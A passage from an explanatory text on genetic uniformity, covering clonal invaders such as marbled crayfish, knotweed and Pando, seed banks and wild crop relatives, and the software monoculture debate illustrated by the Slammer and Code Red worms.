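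Whether old asexual groups are rarer than expected also depends on how many times animals have lost sex. In the earlier example without extinction, about one asexual lineage in sixteen was more than 40 million years old. Three old groups would match that proportion if animals had lost sex about 48 times. If they had lost it thousands of times, three would be far fewer than expected, which would mean most asexual lineages had died out young. These losses are hard to count because new asexual lineages can look just like their sexual relatives, as in the New Zealand snail.

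## Clones that thrive, and escape from natural enemies

Younger clones show more than the old asexual groups do about what happens when one genotype becomes very common. Several have spread across countries or continents with almost no genetic variation, and they are the best evidence that a uniform population is not bound to fail.

### A crayfish from the aquarium trade

The marbled crayfish first appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995. It descends from the slough crayfish, a sexually reproducing species from Florida and southern Georgia, but has three sets of chromosomes instead of two. Every marbled crayfish is female, and her unfertilised eggs develop into copies of her. People have released their pets into ponds and rivers, and *Procambarus virginalis Lyko, 2017* lists 17 countries with established wild populations.

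The largest invasion is in Madagascar, where the crayfish arrived around 2005. By 2017 it occupied about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly a hundred times the area it had occupied ten years earlier. Andriantsoa, Tönges and colleagues (2019), in *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar*, found it at elevations from 3 to nearly 1,500 metres, in a polluted city lake and in a rice field fed by thermal water at 37°C. Local people now farm and sell it for food, which helps it spread.

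For *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* (2021), Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues sequenced animals from ten European populations. Each differed from an animal of the oldest known aquarium line at about 6,000 places in a genome of some 3.5 billion DNA letters. Populations in Europe and Madagascar had begun to diverge, but only slightly. The researchers also trapped crayfish for ten days in a 9-hectare German lake and estimated from recaptures of marked animals that it held about 23,000 adults. They estimated that there were 192,000 crayfish of all sizes, or two per square metre, but with a large standard error of 67,000 because small animals are hard to count.

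Early success in a new clone, such as this crayfish, is consistent with the Red Queen hypothesis. Andriantsoa and colleagues contrast the two because they take the hypothesis to mean that a species without genetic variation can hardly adapt or spread. The crayfish will count against the hypothesis only if it still thrives after parasites have had time to adapt to it.

### Knotweed, mud snails and an aspen grove

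Gardeners brought Japanese knotweed to Europe in the 1840s, and according to *New insights into the phylogenetic relationships of Japanese knotweed*, the main form now grows throughout Europe as a single female clone. It spreads from pieces of its underground stems and sets seed only when a related species pollinates it. In North America, by contrast, *Species Identity Drives Geographic Variation in Leaf Traits and Palatability* describes several introductions and genetically varied hybrids with giant knotweed. *Hybridization increases invasive knotweed success* reports that such crosses make knotweed a better invader, so even a very successful clone may gain from new gene combinations.

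The New Zealand snail from the Red Queen studies is also invasive, and is known abroad as the mud snail. Only asexual snails have become established outside New Zealand. A handful of lineages have reached every continent except Antarctica, according to *Invasive freshwater snails are less sensitive to population density than native conspecifics*. In some streams they eat most of what the algae and plants produce. *Adaptive responses and invasion* reports that a single clone, US 1, has spread rapidly through the western United States since 1987.

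Pando, a stand of trembling aspen in Utah whose trunks all grow from one root system, is far older than any of these invasions. *Post-glacial biogeography of trembling aspen inferred from habitat models* gives its size as 43 hectares, with 47,000 stems and an estimated mass of 6,000 tonnes. The number of stems is an old estimate from samples, according to UAI Notícias' *Nos EUA, uma floresta com milhares de troncos é um único organismo* (2026).

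Researchers estimate Pando's age from the mutations its stems have accumulated. An early version of their study put it at 16,000 to 80,000 years, according to Live Science's *Pando, the world's largest organism, may have been growing nonstop*. They later narrowed this to about 12,000 to 37,000 years. The range is still wide because rare mutations are hard to tell from sequencing errors. The researchers concede in *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando* that either they missed about 80% of the true mutations or only 20% of those they found are real.

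Even the lowest of these ages would show that one genotype can last for thousands of years. Pando is weaker evidence about what happens when a genotype becomes common, because it covers less than half a square kilometre and belongs to one of the most genetically diverse tree species in North America. A parasite that specialised in Pando would find no other stand of the same genotype.

Pando is now losing trunks faster than it replaces them. Deer and cattle eat the young shoots, as they would in a genetically mixed aspen forest, so uniformity is not the obvious cause. *Pando in pieces* (2022) found that fences adequately protected only about 16% of the stand, and roughly half had no fence. Many shoots in the fenced part are the same age, whereas Pando had lasted for centuries with trunks of many ages. Friends of Pando, a conservation group, reported local improvements in 2025 and 2026.

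Old aspen clones do decline in one respect. Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010), in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, found that male fertility falls as a clone ages. A likely reason is that mutations that damage pollen do not stop the roots from sending up new trunks, so selection is unlikely to remove them.

### What helps a clone spread

Avoiding the twofold cost of sex matters most in a new place with plenty of room. If every female crayfish in an empty lake leaves ten surviving offspring, one clonal founder has 100,000 descendants in the fifth generation, while a sexual pair has 6,250.

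A sexual species also has to get both a male and a female to a new place, unless a female arrives already mated. Two founders have an even chance of being the same sex. A clonal species needs only one survivor, which probably helps explain why clonal species are over-represented more than fourfold among invertebrate pests, a figure given in *Unravelling the Paradox of Loss of Genetic Variation during Invasion*.

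Clonal plants are common among invaders too. *Regional differences in clonal Japanese knotweed* cites a survey in which 70% of 468 invasive species were clonal. But botanists usually call a plant clonal if it can spread by runners or underground stems, even if it also sets seed, so the survey doesn't show that most invaders reproduce only asexually.

Some clones also tolerate a wide range of conditions. In 1965 the botanist Herbert Baker suggested that successful weeds may have a "general-purpose genotype", which copes reasonably well almost anywhere. Selection among clones can favour such a genotype even if specialists do better on average. For example, if warm and cool years alternate, a specialist clone might multiply by 1.8 in warm years and 0.5 in cool ones, while a generalist multiplies by 1.1 and 1.0. The specialist has the higher average, 1.15 against 1.05, but over each pair of years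 it shrinks by 10% (1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9) while the generalist grows by 10%.

The mud snail looks like a generalist. According to *Population influences desiccation tolerance in an invasive aquatic snail, Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, it survives temperatures from near freezing to 34°C and can grow in water almost as salty as the sea. Asexual animals are not always so tolerant. Ros, Breeuwer and Menken (2008) found that each species of plant-feeding *Bryobia* mite they studied kept to one plant or a group of plants. One widespread asexual species lives only on ivy.

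A single genotype can also grow differently in different surroundings, for example by putting out more shoots in rich soil. Biologists call this phenotypic plasticity. To separate plasticity from inherited differences, researchers collect plants from many places and raise them in the same garden. Differences that persist are probably inherited. With several gardens, researchers can also measure how much each plant changes with its surroundings.

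Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *General‐purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion*, grew knotweed from 128 populations in China, Japan, Europe and North America in two Chinese gardens, one tropical and one temperate. The European and North American plants closely resembled those from around Nagasaki, the likely source of the invasion. Plants from all three regions were shorter than Chinese plants but had many more shoots and about the same mass above ground. The invading clone therefore seems to have brought with it from Japan its habit of spreading sideways.

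The number of shoots varied more from garden to garden for the European and American plants than for the Japanese ones. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of evolution since the introduction, but they call their findings preliminary, and they had plants from only five Japanese populations. The same difference would appear without any later evolution if the plant that founded the invasion happened to be unusually flexible. The invader was also not more flexible in every way, since height, stem thickness and mass varied more from garden to garden for the Chinese plants.

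Cells can also change how active their genes are without altering the DNA sequence, partly by adding or removing chemical marks on the DNA. *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* describes it as very likely that marbled crayfish use such marks to adapt, because they have almost no genetic differences for selection to work on. As supporting evidence, Andriantsoa and colleagues cite findings that marbled crayfish have fewer of these marks than slough crayfish on more than 2,000 genes, and that their gene activity varies more. But nobody has shown that the marks help the animals cope with a new habitat.

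The argument for adaptation through these marks also holds only if marbled crayfish needed to adapt. Slough crayfish already live in waters with a range of temperatures and acidity, so the clone may have inherited their tolerance. Lambertini, Riis and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic diversity in three invasive clonal aquatic species in New Zealand*, suggest that three water weeds with very little genetic variation may likewise have succeeded because traits they already had happened to suit New Zealand. If so, the weeds might do badly when conditions change beyond what those traits can handle.

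### Leaving parasites behind

An invader may also succeed because it has moved to a place its parasites and predators have not reached, an advantage called enemy release. A small group of founders carries only some of the parasites found in its native range. Some of these die out because hosts are still scarce, and others because the new place lacks a second host species they need.

Mitchell and Power (2003), in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, tested whether plants escape disease when they spread to a new region, using 473 species that had spread from Europe to the United States. On average, 84% fewer kinds of fungus and 24% fewer kinds of virus infected a species in the United States than in Europe. Plants that had escaped more of their pathogens were more widely reported as harmful invaders.

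In *Introduced species and their missing parasites* (2003), Torchin, Lafferty and colleagues reported a similar pattern in animals. They compared 26 species, from molluscs to mammals, in their native and new ranges. On average, a species had 16 kinds of parasite in its native range. In its new range, it had only about three of these, plus about four others it had picked up there. A smaller proportion of the animals there were infected, too.

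These comparisons may overstate the release from natural enemies. A widespread species has different parasites in different parts of its native range, so founders from one valley or harbour would never have carried most of them. Researchers also find fewer parasites where they have looked less. Parasite counts do not measure how much harm the parasites did, so the link between lost pathogens and invasive success could have other causes.

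Most of the species in the two studies reproduce sexually, so enemy release is not unique to clones. But clones may gain more from it, as the earlier toy calculation for the Red Queen illustrates. If 80% of hosts encounter a parasite that sterilises its host, a population of one clone has a fitness of 0.20, compared with 0.46 for a sexual population of ten equally common genotypes. If moving abroad cuts the encounter rate to 20%, the clone's fitness rises to 0.80, but the sexual population's rises only to 0.49.

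Marbled crayfish may depend less on escape than on inherited resistance. Crayfish plague, an oomycete disease, has wiped out major crayfish populations in Europe. When Andriantsoa and colleagues tested 100 marbled crayfish from Madagascar, 96 had undetectable or very low levels of the pathogen's DNA, and the other four had too little to confirm. This could be enemy release, but marbled crayfish also resist the pathogen well when researchers expose them to it, including a strain from the western United States that their ancestors probably never encountered.

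*Host-pathogen coevolution drives innate immune response to Aphanomyces astaci infection* attributes this resistance to the slough crayfish, which probably coevolved with other strains of the pathogen. On this account, defences that evolved in a sexual species protect the clone. If the pathogen overcomes them, the clone has no easy way to produce new combinations of genes.

### How long the escape lasts

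An invader can gain enemies over time. Some arrive later from its native range, and local parasites may acquire the ability to infect it. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*, compared 124 European plant species that now grow in North America. Those introduced 400 years ago had six times as many kinds of pathogen as those introduced 40 years ago. Plants with larger ranges also had more pathogens, so time was not the only cause.

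Pathogen counts don't show whether the invader is harmed. Diez and colleagues (2010) looked for harm in New Zealand, and report in *Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species* that introduced plants grew worse in soil their own species had occupied, and that this effect was stronger in species that had been in the country longer. We would expect this if harmful soil organisms build up around an invader.

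Both studies compare different species, most of which are not single clones. They suggest that an escape from natural enemies lasts for decades or centuries, but they don't show how a uniform invader fares when the escape ends. A clone could lose more at that point, because its members share the same defences. Knotweed has been in Europe for about 180 years, so it is a better test of this than the crayfish or the US 1 snail.

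### Which clones people notice

A clone's age limits what its survival can prove. The table shows how likely a clone would be to last as long as each of these has, assuming every widespread clone has the same chance of collapsing each year.

| Clone | Approximate time so far | Chance of lasting this long at a 1% yearly risk | At a 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbled crayfish | 31 years | 73% | 20% |
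| US 1 mud snail in the western United States | 39 years | 68% | 14% |
| Japanese knotweed in Europe | 180 years | 16% | about 0.01% |
| Pando | at least 12,000 years | practically zero | practically zero |

A 1% yearly risk of dying out would end most clones within 70 years, but the crayfish and the snail are too young to rule out such a risk. Knotweed's survival makes it less likely. Pando's survival rules it out for Pando, but that clone never became widespread.

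These clones are also not a random sample, since ecologists chose to study them because they spread. If a hundred clones had reached Europe in the 1840s, each with a 1% chance of dying out every year, about 16 would survive today, and textbooks would describe only those 16. When Maiakovska and colleagues checked reports of marbled crayfish in Europe, some described only a brief appearance of one or a few animals. Nobody knows how many other clones arrived and vanished unnoticed, or whether their uniformity contributed.

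There is also a bias against clones, because people remember a crop that collapsed, while a clone that yields well year after year attracts little attention. Cavendish bananas appear in warnings about monoculture mainly because of the fungus TR4, and seldom because growers have relied on them for more than sixty years. One Chinese variety of white poplar has no known female trees and grows only from cuttings. Foresters have planted it widely across northern China. *Somatic mutations during rapid clonal domestication of Populus alba var. pyramidalis* cites a 1981 count of more than 1.75 million of these trees in one planted forest of 8.8 square kilometres. A fair assessment of clones would have to include this variety, whatever its record on disease.

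To estimate how often widespread clones fail, we need to divide the number of collapses by the total number of years that all such clones have been in use. Two collapses among ten clones, each grown for a century, would be one per 500 years of use. The same two collapses among 200 clones would be one per 10,000 years. We can't get the rate from lists of famous disasters, which give only the number of collapses, or from lists of successful invaders, which leave out the clones that failed.

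### Clones among the pathogens

Several crop pathogens have also been successful clones. The potato blight lineage of the 1840s lasted almost a century in the United States, and the banana fungus TR4 has spread between continents as a clone. A pathogen benefits from cloning much as a weed does, because one spore can start an epidemic and its descendants keep the gene combination that worked.

Uniformity can also be a weakness in a pathogen. A potato variety with even one of the four resistance genes that could detect the old blight might have stopped the whole lineage.

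## Seed banks and wild relatives as reserves of diversity

Wild potatoes in Mexico had genes that could have stopped the blight of 1845, but breeders took about sixty years to breed them into the crop. Governments and research institutes run seed banks partly to shorten such delays. A seed bank keeps samples of many varieties, mostly as frozen seed, and catalogues each sample as an accession. The samples include landraces, which are farmers' traditional varieties, and crop wild relatives, which are wild plants related closely enough to a crop to provide genes for it through breeding or gene transfer.

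### From a wild plant to a new variety

The table gives the steps for an annual cereal. The times are rough and depend on the crop, the climate and the budget.

| Step | Approximate time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect seed from many plants | One season | Collectors miss rare gene variants or whole populations |
| Dry and freeze the seed | Weeks to months | Damp or warm seed dies sooner |
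| Test whether it germinates | A week or two, repeated every few years | Nobody does the test, and the sample dies unnoticed |
| Regrow ageing samples | One season | The new seed differs genetically from the old |
| Screen for a useful trait | Weeks to years | No accession has the trait |
| Cross the trait into the crop and remove unwanted genes | Two to eight years | A harmful gene stays attached to the useful one |
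| Test, multiply and release the variety | Two to five years | The pathogen has changed in the meantime |

Seed banks usually dry barley seed to a moisture content of 3–7% and keep it at about −18 °C, according to *Advancing the Conservation and Utilization of Barley Genetic Resources*. Seed stored at 4 °C ages faster. It is often unclear how long a particular sample will last. *Enhanced Seed Viability Correlates with Husk Adhesion in Barley (Hordeum vulgare L.)* could not estimate lifespans for the seed it studied, because no record was available of how well the seed germinated when it went into storage.

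Regrowing a sample replaces old seed, but it can also lose rare gene variants. If a variant makes up 1% of the gene copies in a sexual population, a sample of 50 plants, which carries 100 copies, has a 37% chance of missing it. With 150 plants, the chance falls to 5%. *Conserving Plants in Gene Banks and Nature* (Greene, Kisha and colleagues, 2014) recommends collecting from more than 150 plants of species like the wild clover it studied. It also cites two comparisons in which beans from a seed bank had less diversity than the same landraces on farms, probably because of how the bank had regrown them. Hopi maize from Arizona also changed after a bank multiplied it in Iowa. A Mexican maize did not change, and the researchers who studied it credited careful sampling and regrowing.

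Crossing a wild gene into a crop also brings in thousands of unwanted genes. *Molecular Mapping and Transfer of Quantitative Trait Loci (QTL) for Sheath Blight* notes that the wild rice *Oryza nivara* crosses easily with cultivated rice but sheds its seed and has long bristles and some sterile flowers. Breeders therefore cross the first hybrid back to the crop, keep the offspring that have the useful gene, and repeat. Each round halves the average share of wild DNA, from one half in the first hybrid to less than 1% after six crosses back to the crop.

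DNA close to the useful gene is harder to remove, because recombination seldom separates neighbouring genes. If it separates a harmful gene from the useful one in 5% of eggs or pollen grains, the two have a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of staying together through six rounds, unless breeders select against the harmful one. The first hybrid and six further crosses take seven years at one generation a year, or less than two and a half in the tropics, where rice can produce three crops a year.

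### One accession of wild rice

Grassy stunt virus, which an insect, the brown planthopper, spreads, dwarfs rice plants and leaves them with little or no grain. In the early 1970s it was ruining harvests in South and Southeast Asia, and the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines searched its collection for resistance. Barclay, in *Feral play*, reports that IRRI screened 7,000 lines. *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification* gives 6,723 cultivated accessions plus several wild species, and *Identification of Major Effect QTLs for Agronomic Traits and CSSLs in Rice* gives 5,000 accessions and 1,000 breeding lines. All three report that only one was resistant, a sample of *O. nivara* from Uttar Pradesh in India (accession 101508).

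Finding a trait this rare takes a large collection. If one accession in 7,000 has it, a bank with 1,000 accessions has a 13% chance of containing it, and a bank with 7,000 has a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires about 21,000 accessions. The one-in-7,000 rate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on a single discovery. The trait was probably more common among the wild rices, since most of the lines IRRI tested were cultivated.

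The resistance came from one dominant gene, so a plant needed only one copy. *Inheritance of Resistance to Grassy Stunt Virus in Rice* (Nuque, Aguiero and Ou, 1982) describes crosses between the accession and susceptible varieties. IRRI released three resistant varieties in 1974. Another, IR36, became the main rice in the Philippines within a year of its release and covered 11 million hectares of Asia in the early 1980s. *Rice 'IR36'* (Gray, Mahama and Suza) cites an estimate that it gave farmers an extra billion dollars' worth of rice a year between 1980 and 1984. IR36 resisted several pests and diseases, so the wild gene explains only part of its success.

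Collectors have never found that population of *O. nivara* again, according to the rice breeder Gurdev Khush. The stored seed may therefore have been the only remaining source of the gene. IRRI gave a duplicate to the United States in 1985, and the American seed collection, NPGS, still lists it as resistant to grassy stunt.

By then, however, the virus had changed. The April 1983 issue of IRRI's newsletter, which also carried Peralta, Fontanilla and Ferrer's *Brown Planthopper Resurgence on IR36 in Mindanao Philippines*, reported tests of an unidentified rice disease. Grassy stunt had infected only 2 of 105 *O. nivara* plants, but the new disease infected 52 of 56. Among 17 IRRI varieties, infection rates were 7 to 35% for grassy stunt and 83 to 97% for the new disease. *Rice Grassy Stunt Virus Strain Causing Tungrolike Symptoms in the Philippines* (Hibino, Cabauatan and colleagues, 1985)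 identified the cause as a new strain of grassy stunt virus.

IR36 also resisted the planthopper itself, but this protection weakened. Peralta and colleagues reported planthopper damage on IR36 after six years of widespread planting. The insects were most numerous in plots where farmers had sprayed insecticide when planthopper numbers peaked, because the spray killed the predators that normally controlled them. The team also saw signs that the planthoppers had evolved the ability to feed on IR36.

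The gene still did a great deal of good, and *Interspecific Hybridization* describes grassy stunt as now rare in farmers' fields. But Cabauatan, Cabunagan and Choi report in *Rice viruses transmitted by the brown planthopper Nilaparvata lugens Stål* that virus diseases severely affected more than 485,000 hectares in southern Vietnam in 2005 and 2006 and destroyed 828,000 tonnes of rice. Many of the sick plants tested in 2006 had grassy stunt virus, often together with a second virus, so the wild gene's failure can't account for the whole loss.

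### Wild genes in potatoes and bananas

Later strains of the blight pathogen escaped detection by the first resistance genes from wild potatoes, as rusts have done in wheat, so breeders have had to look for more in other wild potatoes.

A seed bank can shorten the recovery from an epidemic, but it can't prevent the first losses, because they come before anyone knows which gene to look for. Even a well-stocked seed bank in Dublin could not have prevented the Irish famine. If breeders had found a resistant wild potato in the autumn of 1845 and made one cross a year, they would have finished the first hybrid and six further crosses in 1852, after the worst of the famine. They might still have spared Ireland the later crop failures of the 1860s and 1870s.

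Replacing a crop variety is easier if the alternative is already close to use, as ordinary cytoplasm was when American seed companies gave up Texas cytoplasm. Cereal seed multiplies fairly quickly. If a hectare of rice needs 50 kilograms of seed and yields 4,000, each harvest provides eighty times the seed sown. At that rate, one kilogram can become about 41 million kilograms in four seasons, enough to plant some 800,000 hectares. Most of the delay comes earlier, in finding the gene and breeding it into a variety that farmers want.

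Cavendish bananas need a different method because they almost never produce seeds. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology put a single gene from a wild South-East Asian banana into a Cavendish plant, so they did not have to spend years removing other wild genes. According to the *Safety assessment* (2023) from Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), the food regulator for both countries, the gene makes a protein that lets the plant detect the fungus TR4 and switch on its defences.

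Australia's gene technology regulator, OGTR, licensed the new banana QCAV-4 for commercial growing in February 2024. OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan* (2024) attaches general conditions for continued oversight. FSANZ (2024) approved the fruit as food, and sellers must label it as genetically modified. According to ISAAA's *Australia Approves Commercial Planting of GM Banana*, it was the first genetically modified banana that any country had approved for commercial production.

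In July 2026 FSANZ's *A1274 Food derived from disease resistant banana line QCAV 4* still described QCAV-4 as a "safety net", which the university intends for use if TR4 seriously damages Australian farms. Growing it in New Zealand would require a separate approval. The Australian licence doesn't cover Ecuador or the Philippines, whose own regulators would have to decide.

QCAV-4 is still a clone, so a strain of the fungus that its new protein doesn't detect might infect every plant. But Australian growers are in a better position than the exporters who grew Gros Michel, because they have QCAV-4 ready before Cavendish fails and would not have to start looking for a replacement after losing their plantations.

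### Svalbard and Aleppo

Fire, war or a broken freezer can destroy a seed bank's collection, so the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, keeps duplicates from other banks. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) gives a total of 1,401,285 samples after the June 2026 deposit. The vault has room for 4.5 million. In spring 2026 it listed 132 depositors and 6,536 species. NordGen, the Nordic organisation that operates the vault, counted 46,781 new samples in 2025.

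News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026) explains that depositors keep ownership of their seeds and that the vault can't distribute them. A breeder who needs a gene must go to the bank that sent the sample. The vault protects against the loss of a collection, but screening and breeding take place elsewhere.

The war in Syria was the first test of the Svalbard vault. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its main seed bank near Aleppo and had sent duplicates of much of it to Svalbard. After fighting cut off access to the collection, ICARDA began withdrawing the duplicates in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seed to the vault. In February 2026 it deposited another 1,164 samples of wheat, barley, chickpea, lentils and triticale. The duplicates worked as intended, but ICARDA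 needed years of planting and harvesting to turn them back into a collection that breeders could use.

Other collections have less protection. Ukraine's national collection has more than 154,300 samples, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports that the country has sent about 10% of it to Svalbard. Ukraine has also moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country, where a permanent backup centre opened at the end of 2025.

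Frozen seed is also a poor way to preserve a clone. According to Granitto's *Svalbard Seed Vault to Receive First Olive Seeds*, the vault received its first olive seeds in 2026, some from open-pollinated trees in a collection at Córdoba. Each seed from those trees has a new genotype, half of it from whichever tree supplied the pollen. The vault can store the olive's gene variants, but growers who want a particular variety back need cuttings from a living tree. Potato seeds don't reproduce a particular variety either, and Cavendish bananas have no seeds to store. Curators keep such clones as plants in fields or as tissue in laboratories.

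### Missing plants and missing records

*Global conservation priorities for crop wild relatives* (Castañeda-Álvarez, Khoury and colleagues, 2016) modelled where 1,076 wild species and subspecies related to 81 crops grow, and compared these ranges with seed banks' records. The banks had no samples of 313 of them (29%) and fewer than ten samples of another 257 (24%). More than 95% had too few samples to represent the range of places where they grow. The largest gaps were around the Mediterranean, in the Near East, in western and southern Europe, in South-East and East Asia, and in South America.

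Collectors may have filled some of these gaps in the ten years since. The last figure is probably the most important, because a few samples of a species can easily miss the useful gene. IRRI needed one particular population of *O. nivara*, and seed from elsewhere in the species' range might have been useless against grassy stunt.

Breeders can struggle to find the right seed even when a bank holds it. *Mining the Australian Grains Gene Bank for Rust Resistance in Barley* reports on 318 accessions selected for their Eastern European origin. Genetic tests reduced these to 287 distinct accessions, of which 145 had no recorded origin more precise than Eastern Europe. A breeder looking for plants from a damp valley where rust is common could not have used the catalogue to tell which of those 145 came from one.

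Seed banks around the world hold about 466,500 barley accessions, many of them probably duplicates, and testing each one against nine strains of powdery mildew would take 4.2 million tests. *Selection of Spring Barley Varieties for Exploiting Quantitative Resistance for Powdery Mildew* describes tests of 2,804 Czech accessions against nine strains collected between 1953 and 2016. Some accessions had incomplete results because too few of their seeds germinated. Fifty-nine others, whose resistance came from wild barley or a related grass, withstood all or nearly all of the strains.

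### Frozen seed and living plants

Seed stops evolving once it is frozen, while pathogens outside continue to change. Many conservationists therefore want farmers to keep growing landraces and wild relatives to be protected where they grow. *Co-evolution in a landrace meta-population* found that barley populations on one island differed in their resistance to two forms of a fungus, and that the mix of the two forms varied from field to field. Greene and colleagues cite seven farmers' varieties of rice that adapted on farms over 17 years as farming methods changed, while the stored seed did not.

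Plants that evolve alongside a pathogen do not always resist it better. *Red Queen and the seed bank* (2011) compared stored and farm-grown samples of a traditional Moroccan barley. According to Greene and colleagues, the stored barley had more of the strong, strain-specific kind of resistance to some current strains of powdery mildew. Storage had preserved rare resistance genes that had disappeared from the fields.

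The mildew may have become worse at infecting older genotypes as it adapted to newer ones, like the parasites in the Belgian pond mud. If so, old seed may be useful again because the pathogen has not encountered it for decades. But the barley genes could also have disappeared from farms by chance, and the advantage applied to only some strains.

How often collectors should return depends on how fast the living population changes. When researchers revisited the sites of two wild potato species in 1978 and 1992, all the new samples of one species and most of the other's differed from those collected in 1958. Greene and colleagues found much less change in their wild clover, which grows only in a small part of Washington State. Seed they had frozen in 1995 and 2004 was about as diverse as plants sampled in 2009, although one of the four populations had lost some diversity. Genetic differences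 between places were three times as strong as those between years, so a collector of this clover would have gained more by visiting another site than by returning to the same one a decade later.

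## Software monocultures as a test of the biological analogy

A software company may sell millions of identical copies of a program, which makes them more uniform than any crop. Computer scientists have warned since at least the 1990s that uniform software would suffer as uniform crops do, so there is now a long record to compare with the warning.

### The case against uniform software

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, argued from biology that an attack developed on one computer is likely to work on thousands of others with the same software. They noted that the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself between computers on a network without anyone's help, could infect only a few types of machine.

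*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) directed the monoculture argument at Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran most personal computers. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), the report blamed the internet's frailty on the company's monopoly and complex code, and Geer lost his job at a security firm after it appeared.

Geer restated the case in a printed debate, *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He feared cascades, in which each captured computer attacks others, and argued that they spread most easily when all machines are alike. He also mentioned the Red Queen, comparing the work of system administrators to the ever-increasing fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance that a crop monoculture needs just to stay where it is. This is closer to Van Valen's use of the name than to the claim about sex.

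The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common software suffers more from worms and viruses. Attackers prefer it because it offers more targets, and an infection spreads faster because each attempt is more likely to reach a vulnerable machine. Parasites also do best on common hosts, but they evolve by chance mutation and selection. A person writing a worm can choose the most common target in advance. *Risks of Monoculture* suggests that the case for diversity may therefore be even stronger in computing than in biology.

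### How fast worms spread

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) tracked it by recording the traffic it sent to unused internet addresses. Early on, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second to random addresses. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Within ten minutes the worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. The researchers counted 74,856 infected machines in half an hour and thought the true number was higher.

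A short calculation comes close to the measured speed. The internet had 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If V of them belong to vulnerable machines and an infected machine tries r addresses a second, it finds a vulnerable one on average every

2³² / (r × V) seconds

At 4,000 scans per second, with 75,000 vulnerable machines on the internet, a machine infected with Slammer finds a new victim in about 14 seconds. Each victim starts scanning at once, so the number of infected machines doubles about every 10 seconds. Growth has to slow as uninfected machines become scarce, as it does in a crop, but Slammer slowed even earlier because its own traffic clogged the network.

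By the same calculation, a few alternative programs would not have stopped the worm. If an infected machine sent copies for an hour before someone disconnected it, it could infect about 250 others, and this number is the worm's R0. In the crop model, stopping an epidemic from growing takes at least R0 equally common varieties, so stopping Slammer would have taken about 250 unrelated database programs. With ten, the doubling time would have lengthened to about a minute and a half, and the worm would still have spread much too fast for people to respond.

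A later worm, Witty, confirmed that rarity offers little protection. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, reports that only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable to Witty, yet it took 30 minutes longer than Slammer to infect its victims.

The vulnerable machines were still only a small part of the internet. Microsoft had released a fix for the database flaw months before Slammer appeared, so the worm could infect only machines without it. Fixes also seem to have reduced the second outbreak of an earlier worm, Code Red. Moore, Shannon and Brown found in *Code-Red* that the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in July 2001, but about 275,000 on the first day of its return in August.

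At first, Code Red spread slowly because its own copies were too uniform. Every copy of the original version generated the same list of "random" addresses, so the copies kept probing the same machines. A new version gave each copy its own list, and this small change set off the July outbreak.

### Which attacks diversity stops

Schneier co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* but later revised his view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he points out that computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, antivirus software and network defences. The Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He adds that a company running two systems needs more expertise, and that one system set up by experts is much safer than two set up by people who know them less well. Two systems also provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties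 grown in South America. Bradner (2004) made a similar objection. Ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about a tenth of an organisation's machines exposed to any one attack, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three.

In 2007 the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three kinds.

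| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup with great care |
| Technology | Errors in the software | Harms, because one attack works on every machine |
| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Helps, because diverse machines offer more ways in |

The workshop's experts believed that configuration attacks were the commonest, but they had no data to confirm it.

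Diversity protects the farmer with ten varieties, but it can make a network less safe when its machines trust one another. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of being able to break into any given kind of machine, independently of the other kinds. The attacker then has a 10% chance of getting into a network with one kind of machine and a 65% chance of getting into a network with ten. If the machines trust one another, breaking into one may let the attacker capture them all. The farmer also has a 65% chance of losing at least one variety, but losing one does not expose the rest.

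Different systems may also share a component, as different maize hybrids shared Texas cytoplasm. Bain, Faatz and colleagues examined several widespread attacks, including the Morris worm, and concluded that services and applications common to different systems offset the gains from diversity. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because computers must follow the same rules to exchange data.

Birman and Schneider argue in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that attackers would respond to whatever defence they met, and that a sensible policy is to install uniform software and diversify it automatically.

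### Random differences between copies

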